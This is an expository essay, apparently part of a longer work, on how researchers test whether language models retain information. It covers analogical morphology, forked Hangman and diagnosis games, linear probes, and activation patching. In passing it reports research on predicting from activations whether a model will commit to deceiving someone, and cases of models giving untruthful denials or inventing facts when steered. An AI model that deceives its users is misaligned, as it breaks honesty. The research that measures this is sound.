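*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) examined how English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ness" or "-ity". The researchers generated 200 adjectives that appear nowhere in GPT-J's training data, 50 for each of four endings. Adjectives in "-ish", such as "friquish", almost always take "-ness", and those in "-able", such as "tegornable", strongly prefer "-ity". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", such as "cormasive" and "momogorous", can take either. For each adjective, the researchers checked to which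 noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability.

The study compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler programs fitted to the same training data. One worked out general rules. The other stored examples and chose the ending whose stored words were most similar, in total, to the new word. On the regular endings, the two programs agreed with GPT-J equally often. On the variable endings, the best match was a version of the example-based program that counted every occurrence of a word separately. It agreed with GPT-J on 68.8% of the "-ive" words and 70.3% of the "-ous" words, while the best rule-based figures were 66.2% and 65.7%. Only the "-ous" difference was statistically significant. The results for the invented words therefore slightly favour examples over rules.

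Real words gave clearer evidence. For 89.5% of nearly 49,000 adjectives, GPT-J preferred the noun form that was more common in its training data. It was also more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even when the adjective had an ending as regular as "-ish". A rule that adds "-ness" to every adjective ending in "-ish" would treat common and rare words alike, so GPT-J must retain something about individual words.

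GPT-J's preferences need not come from a set of stored examples. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training data. The example-based program keeps 1,544 copies and adds up their similarity to a new word such as "pepulative". A program that kept one copy and multiplied its similarity by 1,544 would get the same total and always make the same choice, so the answers alone could not show which method was used. GPT-J may use neither, since training could have adjusted its weights to produce roughly the right preferences without a separate entry for any word. Hofmann and colleagues' description of the storage as "implicit" and "distributed" is compatible with this possibility, but the image of every example leaving a trace is not.

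The study therefore supports retention, the weakest of the three claims about memory, and specifically retention of learned frequencies. It doesn't show that GPT-J keeps a record of any particular occurrence of a word. The "like humans" part of the headline also needs qualifying, because GPT-J matched the majority choices of 22 native speakers on the invented words less often than either simpler program did. This is apparently because people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern rather than how often each word occurs.

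### Manipulations that separate recall from fluency

Useful manipulations for a chatbot make an event harder to recall but no harder to write about. Delay is the obvious choice for people, but time alone has no effect on a model. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do arithmetic between studying a word list and being tested on it, and it still recognised every word, as expected, since the list was still in its context window. Janik lengthened the gap for GPT-J by repeating the words "Humpty Dumpty". Recall was poor when the question came straight after the list, best after about ten repetitions, and then declined slowly. So when delay is used, the original material needs to be removed before the test, as in the scrub-jay experiment.

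Interference had a larger effect. Janik replaced some of the filler with ten new facts. Recall fell somewhat when these facts gave the colours of countries on a map, and much further when they gave the jobs of the people on the original list, although "Paul is a physicist" doesn't contradict "Paul has a guitar". This kind of drop is informative because the new facts make it harder for the model to find the right fact about Paul, but no harder to write the sentence about his possessions. Janik acknowledged that the transformer's design may be directly responsible here, since attention works by matching, and both facts about Paul match a question about him.

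Similar distractors test whether a system keeps items apart. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a long list of invented objects and places, then asked whether particular pairs had been on it. Each wrong pair joined an object from the list to a place from the list that did not belong with it, so a system that relied only on how familiar the names were would accept right and wrong pairs equally often. When each object had only one place, GPT-4.1 accepted 97.0% of the right pairs and 16.9% of the wrong ones, so it was using information about which object went with which place. When each object had 20 places, it accepted 98.8% of the right pairs and 52.5% of the wrong ones, a deterioration that a test using only right pairs would have missed.

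The second pair of figures should be read with some caution. Cao and colleagues describe 20 objects and 20 places at each level. If each object goes with 20 places, every possible pair is already on the list, so it is unclear where the wrong pairs came from. But their simpler experiment with people and locations supports the same conclusion. Accuracy fell from 0.991 to 0.915 when each person and location appeared in two facts instead of one.

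Distractors similar in meaning to the studied material are a weaker test than they seem. Cao and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and asked about the missing word they all suggest, "sleep". The model wrongly recognised such words 11.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% for other unstudied words. Cao and colleagues count this as a human-like false memory, but people in the original experiments accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had studied. The two open models that Cao and colleagues tested never accepted the missing words.

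The most effective guard against fluent guessing is to offer false answers that are as plausible as the true one. A chatbot that says a council met in the town hall may be right only because councils usually meet there. If the minutes record a meeting in a library, and the alternatives are a school, a church and a museum, general knowledge is of little help. Janik applied the same principle by shuffling names and possessions between runs, so that the model could not succeed by choosing the pairing that was most likely in general. The tester should also ask the same questions of a copy of the chatbot that had no access to the minutes, because details that look equally plausible to a person may not be equally probable for the model.

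If that copy guesses at random among the four places, and among four options on each of 19 other independent questions, it will get about five right, and its chance of getting 15 or more is roughly four in a million. A chatbot that scores 15 after the minutes have left its context window must have kept information about the meeting somewhere, perhaps in a saved note. If it scores five but writes an equally assured account, it has stayed fluent after losing the record. To complete the double dissociation, the tester would still need a manipulation that makes the prose worse without lowering the score, such as the ban on common words. All of these measures score text that the chatbot has produced, so it could pass several of them at once through a learned habit of producing the right text.

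## Consistency across held-out questions

A habit of producing the right text works best when a model can still see its own earlier answers. Suppose a chatbot playing twenty questions has said that its object is alive and bigger than a cat. If the player then asks whether it is a teapot, the chatbot can work out the answer from the earlier text without having any object in mind. Its answers are coherent within one conversation. Held-out consistency is agreement between a system's claim and facts or answers to parallel questions that could not have shaped the claim. If an experimenter copies the conversation and puts a different question to each copy, the model can't see either answer when it produces the other, so it can't adjust one to fit the other.

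Some published tests measure only coherence. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a set of conversational tests, includes a version of twenty questions. The model is supposed to pick a secret word from a fixed list, then answer a program's questions about the word's categories ("Is it a type of mammal?"). It loses as soon as an answer contradicts its earlier ones. It can therefore win without choosing a word, by keeping its answers consistent.

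Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, used a similar game to look for contradictions. They reasoned that a model with no stored object would have to check each new answer against a growing list of earlier ones, and would eventually contradict itself. They told GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-Mini to imagine an object, then asked up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight, density or hardness with those of other things. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, most often after 20 to 30 questions. GPT-4o finished 27 of its 200 games without a contradiction. The contradictions are evidence against a stored object, since somebody picturing a piano can compare it with each new thing and ignore the earlier answers. A model that is better at checking a long record would also contradict itself less, so the 27 games without a contradiction are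 not evidence that GPT-4o had stored an object.

### Asking the same conversation more than once

The simplest held-out test is to regenerate the chatbot's last reply. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) imagine a player who gives up at twenty questions and asks the chatbot what its object was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. When the player regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. That would not happen if it had settled on an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues infer this behaviour from how models sample text, and they report no trials. They add that a hidden note of the object would easily solve the problem.

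Huang and colleagues turned the same idea into a measurement. Each trial began with the same scripted exchange, in which a user asks the model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 and the model replies that it has. The experimenters then asked about one number, such as "Is it 7?", and ran 200 trials for each of the ten numbers. If the model picks a number in every trial and answers honestly, the share of yes answers to "Is it 7?" equals the share of those trials in which it picked 7. The ten shares should therefore add up to about one.

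Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never answered yes in 2,000 questions, so their shares added up to zero. A player who has a number between 1 and 10 can't truthfully deny all ten. Three models had totals fairly close to 1: LLaMA-3.1-8B (0.980), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and LLaMA-3.1-405B (1.195).

Huang and colleagues count a total nearer to one as better performance, but a model can reach one without having a number, either by answering yes at random one time in ten or by answering yes only to 7. GPT-4o's good result for numbers from 1 to 10 looks like an accident, because its total depended heavily on the range. The total was 2.180 for numbers from 1 to 3, where the model answered yes to about 73% of the questions, and 0.080 for numbers from 1 to 20.

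The design also puts reasoning models at a disadvantage. The experimenters wrote the sentence "I've thought of an integer" themselves, so a model such as DeepSeek-R1 (total 0.640) could not choose a number in private reasoning before it was questioned.

Huang and colleagues' other experiment used a mind-reading trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats the list so that each number appears twice, sets one number aside, then moves and discards the others until one is left. If it follows the steps, the last number always equals the one it set aside. In the first version of the paper, most models did little better than the 10% expected from guessing, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded in 59 of 150 trials. In a revised version, retitled *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials, and o3-mini succeeded in 145, up from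 3.

The printed instructions differ between the versions, which may explain much of the rise. The original last step was to move the first number to the end and then remove the second. A model that followed this literally would remove the number that should stay. The revision reverses the order of these two actions. Models that answered without writing out any reasoning still succeeded in at most 26% of trials.

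However, DeepSeek-R1's perfect score isn't evidence that it retained four numbers. The earlier acknowledgements ("Okay! I've got 4 numbers") were scripted, and the model reports both final numbers in one reply, so it can pick four numbers and work through the whole trick while writing that reply. The trick therefore tests calculation and coherence, and no part of it is held out.

### Forking a game of Hangman

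Baldelli and colleagues combined a full game of Hangman with held-out questions. A simple program played the guesser. It asked the model to host and privately choose an English word, then guessed letters, favouring common ones. After four turns, the experimenters forked the conversation, making several copies and continuing each one separately.

In one copy they ask the model to reveal its word. They then find four other words that fit the board, with the same length, the same letters in the known places and none of the letters already ruled out. They ask about each of the five words in a separate copy, using a yes-or-no question ("Is the secret word 'planet'?"). The model passes if it confirms the word it revealed and rejects the other four.

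In a second task, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis, and the program asks about symptoms. The candidates at the fork are illnesses that fit all the answers so far. If the model has not selected a particular illness, the student may be trying to diagnose a case that has no correct answer.

A model can fail in four ways. Suppose the board shows six letters ending in "-et" and the model reveals "planet". In over-confirmation, it confirms both "planet" and "bucket", as would a model that checked only whether each word fits the board. In state substitution, it rejects "planet" and confirms "bucket". In all denial, it rejects all five words, much as seven of Huang and colleagues' models rejected all ten numbers. In leakage, it names its word in the public conversation before the fork. Baldelli and colleagues count leakage as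 a failure because the word is no longer secret, but it is not a failure of retention, since the visible text now records the word.

The tests covered two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 50 games for each combination of model, task and memory design. The table gives the percentage of games passed. "Conversation only" means the software discarded any private reasoning after each turn. The memory programs were Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS, and the table shows whichever did best in each row. In the notepad design shown, a separate step rewrote a short private note after every reply.

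| Task and model | Conversation only | Best memory program | Full reasoning kept | Private notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 6 | 94 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 14 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 6 | 94 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 8 | 98 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
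| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 28 | 82 | 56 |

In Hangman, models with only the conversation nearly always failed, and the memory programs hardly helped. Keeping the reasoning or adding a notepad let the same models pass most of their games. The notepad usually held fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning took up. The notepad worked less well when the model had to decide for itself when to write in it. Qwen3 32B then passed 12% of its games instead of 92%.

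Some differences in the table are probably noise. Baldelli and colleagues repeated Hangman with GPT-OSS 120B at several forking points, including the original one. With its full reasoning kept, the model passed between 94% and 100% of these games, compared with 82% in the main experiment. The gap between 12% and 98% is much too large to be noise.

The diagnosis results are harder to interpret. Qwen3 32B did badly under every design, largely because it tended to name the illness aloud. Baldelli and colleagues suggest its safety training favours openness, but they didn't test this. GPT-OSS 120B passed only 54% of its games even with all its reasoning available. A model can evidently fail this test while it still has a record of its choice, so a failure is weaker evidence than it appears that the record is missing.

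### How often a guesser would pass

Some of the low scores may be luck. Suppose a model has no secret and answers yes to each of *k* candidates independently, with probability *p*. To pass, it must answer yes to the one it revealed, which has probability *p*, and no to each of the others, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1). Its chance of passing is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1).

With five candidates and *p* = 0.5, this is about 3%. The chance is highest when *p* = 1/*k*, because a model that says yes less often tends to reject its own word, and one that says yes more often tends to accept other words too. For five candidates, the maximum is 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%. Picking one of the five at random would succeed 20% of the time, but the model can't do that here because each copy answers without seeing the others' answers.

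A score of 12% is six passes in 50 games. A guesser with the best possible *p* would do at least that well in about 22% of such experiments, so guessing could explain the conversation-only Hangman scores. GPT-OSS 120B's 26% on diagnosis is hard to explain by guessing, because a guesser would get 13 or more passes out of 50 only about once in 7,000 experiments.

The formula assumes that every candidate is equally likely to get a yes, so it doesn't cover a model with a habitual favourite.

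### What the theorem rules out

In their proof, Baldelli and colleagues argue that a conversation-only model can't meet two requirements at once. The public conversation must leave at least two secrets possible until the rules of the game settle which one it is, and every reply must fit one fixed secret.

1. The board shows five blanks and the player has guessed nothing yet, so the secret could be "plant" or "chess".
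2. The player guesses A. If the secret is "plant", the rules require the host to put an A in the third blank. If it is "chess", they require the host to report a miss.
3. The model works out the probability of each reply from the conversation alone. The conversation is the same whichever word is the secret, so the probabilities are the same too.
4. To be right every time, the model would have to put an A in the third blank with probability one for "plant" and report a miss with probability one for "chess". The same set of probabilities can't do both. If the model splits them evenly, it will be wrong half the time with either word.

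The argument fails when the text and weights together determine the secret. A simple program that always uses "planet" as its secret word is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. It uses only the public conversation, its replies are always consistent with one word, and the player can't identify that word for several turns. The program therefore meets both requirements as Baldelli and colleagues define them.

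### Default words and a sharper test

Language models favour particular answers, somewhat like that program. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret, GPT-OSS 20B's most frequent Hangman word was "python", while Qwen3 32B tended to give "elephant" and Qwen3 235B "apple". On diagnosis, the larger model in each family strongly favoured sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. So a model could pass the forked test by arriving at sarcoidosis afresh in every copy.

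This may be how GPT-OSS 120B passed half its diagnosis games with Mem0. Baldelli and colleagues don't report which illnesses it revealed in those games, so this is only a guess. But the Mem0 record they print from a diagnosis game played by Qwen3 235B contains a single note about not smoking and no illness.

A model can have a default word and still fail, though. GPT-OSS 120B had the strongest default, "planet", but passed only 12% of its conversation-only Hangman games, often because it confirmed several words. A model may readily produce "planet" when asked for its word and still answer yes when asked whether the word is "bucket".

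A tester can distinguish a retained choice from a default by comparing runs with identical public text but different secrets. Suppose two games have the same board and guesses, but the private notes contain "plant" in one and "chess" in the other. The tester asks in each game whether the word is "plant". If the model computes a default from the public text, it should give the same answer in both games. If it has retained its choice, it should answer yes in the first and no in the second. Because answers can vary randomly, the tester would repeat the question many times and compare how often the model says yes in each game.

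In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran a similar experiment with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model saw ten numbered options and was told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made different choices in different runs. It could still have made the same choice in every run, but when Shkolnikov later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

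In another condition, Shkolnikov added a line to the context telling the models that their secret choice was, for example, number 8. The models then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In a third condition, each model picked an option at random and Shkolnikov wrote the pick into the conversation history. Later answers followed it in about 99% of cases. So these models could reliably use a recorded choice, but the instruction to choose secretly did not create one.

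Shkolnikov applies this result to a study by Luo et al., who interrupted guessing games at different points to ask a model what its secret was. The answers changed during the game, which Luo et al. interpreted as a change in the model's belief about the secret. Shkolnikov's models showed a similar drift when they had no planted choice and almost none when they had one. Drifting answers may therefore mean that the model never had a settled belief about the secret.

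The experiment comes from a preprint by an independent researcher and covers only two mid-sized models. It also leaves open whether a model's activations slightly favour one option before the question is asked, which probes might reveal. But the central inference needs little statistical support, because the same text run through the same weights produces the same activations, which can't store different choices.

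### Reasoning that lasts between turns

The theorem applies to a chatbot only if the software gives the model nothing except the public conversation. It therefore doesn't cover the newer GPT and Claude models whose interfaces keep private reasoning between turns.

Claude's API now also protects that reasoning from tampering. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, new accounts using models such as Claude Opus 5.5 can no longer edit the text around a record of reasoning mid-conversation. This is meant to prevent distillation, which is training another model on Claude's output. Anthropic also turns reasoning on by default in Claude 5 and later models.

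In Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, the condition closest to a chatbot of late 2026 is the one that kept the full reasoning, in which all four models passed at least 82% of their Hangman games. So when such a chatbot says it has a word in mind, this may well be true in the sense that a record of the word has been retained. A chat application may work differently from the programming interface, but its user can regenerate the reveal several times. If the word changes, nothing had fixed it, but a word that stays the same could still be the model's default.

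The new protection makes it harder to run experiments that move a secret from one conversation into another, because this may require altering the earlier text. When Anthropic's interface detects such a change, it either rejects the request or drops the reasoning from that point on, depending on a setting. Testers can still fork a conversation, because a fork only adds a question at the end.

Switching models during a game of Hangman could offer another way to test whether the secret word depends on the earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 keeps its earlier reasoning, but one that moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 loses the reasoning Fable produced. A tester could let Fable choose a word, switch to Opus and fork the game, then play other games in which Opus chooses the word and Fable takes over. Both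 sets of games involve a change of model, but only the first loses the earlier reasoning. If the secret depends on that reasoning, answers to held-out questions should become much less consistent in the first set and remain mostly consistent in the second.

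## Reading internal states with probes

Forked conversations show whether a model's answers agree, but they can agree simply because the model defaults to the same word each time. With an open model, researchers can also record the activations behind the answers and check whether they change with the secret word. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as the secret word, from a model's activations.

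### How a linear probe works

The activation at one position in one layer is a list of numbers, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, often several thousand of them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The logistic function turns this total into the probability that the label is "yes":

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the probe had weights 1 and −2 and a constant of 1. Then the total *z* is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and the probability *p* is about 0.88. A total of zero gives a probability of one half. With more than two labels, the probe computes a total for each and converts the totals into probabilities that add up to one.

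To train the probe, a researcher collects activations with known labels and adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions match the labels. The language model's weights stay fixed. She then tests the probe on examples not used in training. This test is essential because a probe with 4,000 weights can nearly always fit 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if she assigned their labels by tossing a coin.

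Many studies report a probe's success as an AUROC score. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Looking for the secret word

A probe can't identify which word a model will later reveal in Hangman if the model has only the public conversation and every game opens with the same text. Suppose we record the activations where the model says it has thought of a word, over many games, and label each recording with the word it later reveals. As in Shkolnikov's experiment, the model would be in the same state each time, so a probe could not distinguish the games.

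If the experimenter varied the opening text, a probe might learn that one wording tends to lead to "planet" and another to "python". That would reveal a default set by the text and the weights, but a classifier that saw only the wording could learn the same thing.

A better experiment compares games with the same public text but different private notes, such as "plant" in one and "chess" in another. The experimenter should record the activation at the last token before the model answers a later guess, because any information about the secret there must have come from the note through attention. An activation recorded at the word "plant" itself would show only that the model was processing that word.

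The experimenter could label each secret word by whether it contains an A, then train the probe on some words and test it on others. But if the player has just asked about the letter A, the probe may only be detecting that the model is about to say yes. So it is also worth probing for something the player hasn't asked about, such as whether the word names a living thing. If that probe failed, it wouldn't show that the model had lost the word, since attention may fetch only what the current answer needs and leave the rest in the note.

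### How a probe can mislead

A probe may succeed by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined probes that predict whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. They also built a control task that gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

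In an invented example, one probe predicts whether a secret word names a living thing with 92% accuracy and scores 88% on the control. Its selectivity is only 4 points, so memorising could explain most of its success. Another probe scores 85% on the real task and 55% on the control, a selectivity of 30 points. The second probe is less accurate but gives better evidence that the activations distinguish living things from other things. Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast with ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, while a more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%.

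*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that a control task is a poor stand-in for a language task, because the best possible solution to a control task is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe appeared to be the least selective of those compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, since the activations may supply the identity of the word.

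That objection matters for Hangman. If the public text is the same in every game, a probe can't learn random labels for the secret words unless the activations identify those words. A high control score would weaken the claim that the model represents living things as a group, but it would support the claim that the secret word is still available. To test availability, the experimenter should shuffle the labels between games, so that knowing the word no longer helps predict the label.

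Researchers now adapt control labels to the specific shortcut they think a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

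A probe may also be picking up the surface text. If the games have different boards, eight blanks in the context make "elephant" a better guess than "apple", and a probe can use this even if the activations hold no trace of a chosen word. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model relies on it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect.

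### Why a match is not yet a representation

Some probes find patterns in a model's activations that resemble a map or a timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes such patterns as structural correspondences, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside the model. Williams argues that a correspondence alone is not representation, because correspondences are too easy to find. For example, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy.

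A correspondence may also be a by-product of something else. Abdou and colleagues found that terms for similar colours produce somewhat similar activations in language models. But people also use those terms in similar sentences, so the model may be relying on patterns of word use that happen to mirror the colours.

For Williams, a correspondence can ground representation only if the system exploits it, meaning that later processing is causally sensitive to the internal relations. Slight differences in the colour of neurons might line up with something in the world, to use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example, but nothing in the brain responds to them. The correspondence must also help explain why the system succeeds at its task, so we need to know what the task is. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about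 the capital but right about what people usually write. Williams suggests using a model's training to decide which kind of success counts, and thinks a model trained only on text might represent things in the world.

A transformer needs information about word order to handle any sentence, so its activations would contain some information about the order of the messages in a conversation even if it had no memory for when things happened. A probe might recover that order, but this would be evidence of such memory only if the model used the information to answer questions such as "What did I tell you first?"

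### Known and unknown names

Much of the recent work on internal signals of knowledge builds on *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

Ferrando and colleagues then examined the activation on the last token of each name using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components, called latents, drawn from a large learned set. For each latent, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did, or the reverse. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of name, so that a latent that worked only for films would not rank highly.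 They also kept separate names for testing.

The best latents were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while another responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues also steered the chat version of the smaller model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name latent slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The unknown-name latent also reduced attention to the name in heads that normally retrieve facts about it, which suggests how the latent might interfere with recall.

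The steering was strong, though, about twice the normal size of the whole activation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the effect but found that changing the unknown-name latent within its usual range barely affected the model's willingness to answer. Copying the latent's value from a question about an unknown name into a matched question about a known name transferred only a small part of the normal difference in refusals. Their method did detect an effect from a different, general refusal signal, so it was able to find effects of this kind. The latents clearly track whether the model knows a name, but they may affect its behaviour much less in ordinary use than the steering suggested.

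In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. For each of four types of name, the test set had 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. Linear probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. Yet under a strict marking scheme, the models, from smallest to largest, gave fully correct answers about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. In 2,520 answers about athletes, including the invented ones, the models refused twice and hedged once.

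### Memory, familiarity or confidence?

The known-name signal is a kind of retained information, because a model couldn't separate famous names from invented ones so reliably without some effect of its training. But it doesn't meet the conditions for memory-like organisation. The same latent responds to Michael Jordan and to a Beatles song, so it doesn't distinguish them. It also doesn't identify any particular occasion when either name appeared in training.

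"Familiarity" describes it better. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) notes that people can recognise something by familiarity alone, without any recollection. For example, you can recognise a face without knowing where you have seen it. A model may likewise be familiar with a name without having the facts to answer a question about it.

The signal does not reliably show whether an answer is right. When Brzezinka tried to separate correct from false answers about the famous athletes, the results were much weaker and less consistent. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) helps explain why. A model may associate Barack Obama with Chicago and wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. It draws on a real association, much as it would for a correct answer, so its activations look similar in both cases. On false answers of this kind, detectors that read the activations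 of Llama models scored between about 0.48 and 0.69 AUROC.

Models may represent confidence separately from familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues found a different latent that distinguished correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.732. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that internal signals of confidence contain information beyond the answer's token probabilities. It also argues that models store this information at one point in the text and retrieve it when they later state their confidence. If so, the stored value would be a better candidate for memory-like organisation than the familiarity latents, because it comes from a particular answer and contributes to a later one.

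### Activations while a model learns new pairings

The familiarity studies examine what models retain from training. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) instead tracked activations while six open models learned new token pairs within a single text. They showed each model the same two tokens repeatedly, then gave it the first and checked whether it predicted the second. The models eventually did so with 90% to 100% accuracy.

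The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the activations for the two tokens, without training a probe. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers compared its value after many repetitions with its value at the first. As accuracy rose, pairs that started out dissimilar became more similar. Once accuracy was high and stable, moderately similar pairs (0.55 to 0.75 at the start) became less similar, while very similar pairs changed little on average.

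This pattern resembles one that some neuroscientists expect in human memory, where moderately similar memories compete and the brain separates them. Kolling and colleagues also found that pairs tended to separate more when the second token resembled many other possible partners. Accuracy later fell in two of the models, after about 40 repetitions in one and 3,000 in the other, and the pattern then disappeared, although the text still fitted in the context window.

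These results show that earlier pairings change how a model processes the same tokens later. But all the pairings were still in the context window and the model's weights never changed, so the effect would not carry over to a new conversation. The experiment also did not test whether moving the activations apart helped the model predict the right token.

The choice of layer also complicates the comparison with brains. Kolling and colleagues measured the last layer because it directly affects the output. In that layer, the activation at the first token largely encodes a prediction of the second, and the activation at the second largely encodes a prediction that the first will appear again. The two activations might become less similar simply because the model assigns higher probabilities to these two different predictions. Measurements in earlier layers would help test this explanation, but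 the researchers have only preliminary results for those layers.

### What a persuasive result needs

A persuasive probe study of the secret word would test the probe on held-out words, which the experimenter did not use to train it. She should also choose the layer without looking at the test results. Brzezinka reports that when the labels were shuffled and the best layer was chosen afterwards, 5% of runs still scored above roughly 0.70 to 0.74, although there was nothing to find. Control labels should therefore go through the same selection as the real ones.

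The study also needs a text-only baseline, which is a classifier or another language model that sees the same words but none of the activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of a Gemma model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They tried to read the word from an intermediate layer by applying the model's final step for turning activations into words. Over ten replies, the top candidate was right at least once for 35% of the secret words, and the top five included the right word for 75%. But another language model that saw only the hints guessed the word at least once for 95%. Without this comparison, readers might have taken the activation results as evidence of information that the hints didn't reveal.

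Activations sometimes predict a model's behaviour better than its text does. *The Point of No Return* (2026) reports attempts to predict, from a model's unfinished reasoning, whether it will commit to deceiving someone. In settings excluded from training, classifiers based on word counts often did no better than chance, while classifiers based on activations reached an AUROC of 0.645 to 0.714. The advantage is modest, and word counts are a weak baseline, since a language model reading the same reasoning might do better.

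A probe should also work when the wording changes. Brzezinka's probes usually transferred well from one type of name to another, but some did much worse when one set of questions began with the Polish for "who is" and the other with "what is". When both sets used the same neutral wording, probes trained on other types of name worked almost perfectly on cities. In Hangman, the experimenter could train the probe on games where the player asks "Is there an A?" and test it on games where the player says "I'll try A".

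Finally, the probe's readings should predict the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the word in the note is "plant" but the probe reads "chess", the model should be more likely than usual to answer as if the word were "chess". Such a match would be much harder to explain as something only the probe had learned, though the experimenter would still have to alter the activations to test whether the model uses them.

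## Removing or altering parts of the system

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find, so researchers also change the suspected state and see whether the answers change. This works well in language models because a researcher can run the same conversation twice, changing only one component.

### Ablation, patching and editing

Ablation tests whether a system needs a component by disabling it and seeing what the system can no longer do. Suppose a model is hosting Hangman with the secret word "plant" in a private note, and a researcher disables some of its attention heads. If the model then gets questions about the word wrong but still writes fluently and follows the rules, it needed those heads to use the note. The heads may not have contained the word, though, because the model may have needed them only to read it from the note.

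Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to test whether their content causes the answer. A researcher could record two games with the same public text, in which the host writes "plant" or "chess" in a private note and then tells the player, "I've thought of a word." The researcher copies the activations over that sentence from the "chess" game into the "plant" game, then asks in separate copies of the patched game whether the word has an A and whether it has an H. The correct answers are yes and no for "plant", but no and yes for "chess". If both answers switch, the copied activations carried information about the word. They could not have carried a ready-made yes or no, because the player had not yet asked anything.

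Researchers often express the effect as a share of the difference between the two runs. Suppose the probability that the model says there is an A is 0.95 in the "plant" game and 0.05 in the "chess" game, and the patch lowers the first figure to 0.23. The patch has closed (0.95 − 0.23) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 80%, of the gap. If the patch closes none of the gap, the copied activations might still contain the word, since the model can still read the note directly from the context.

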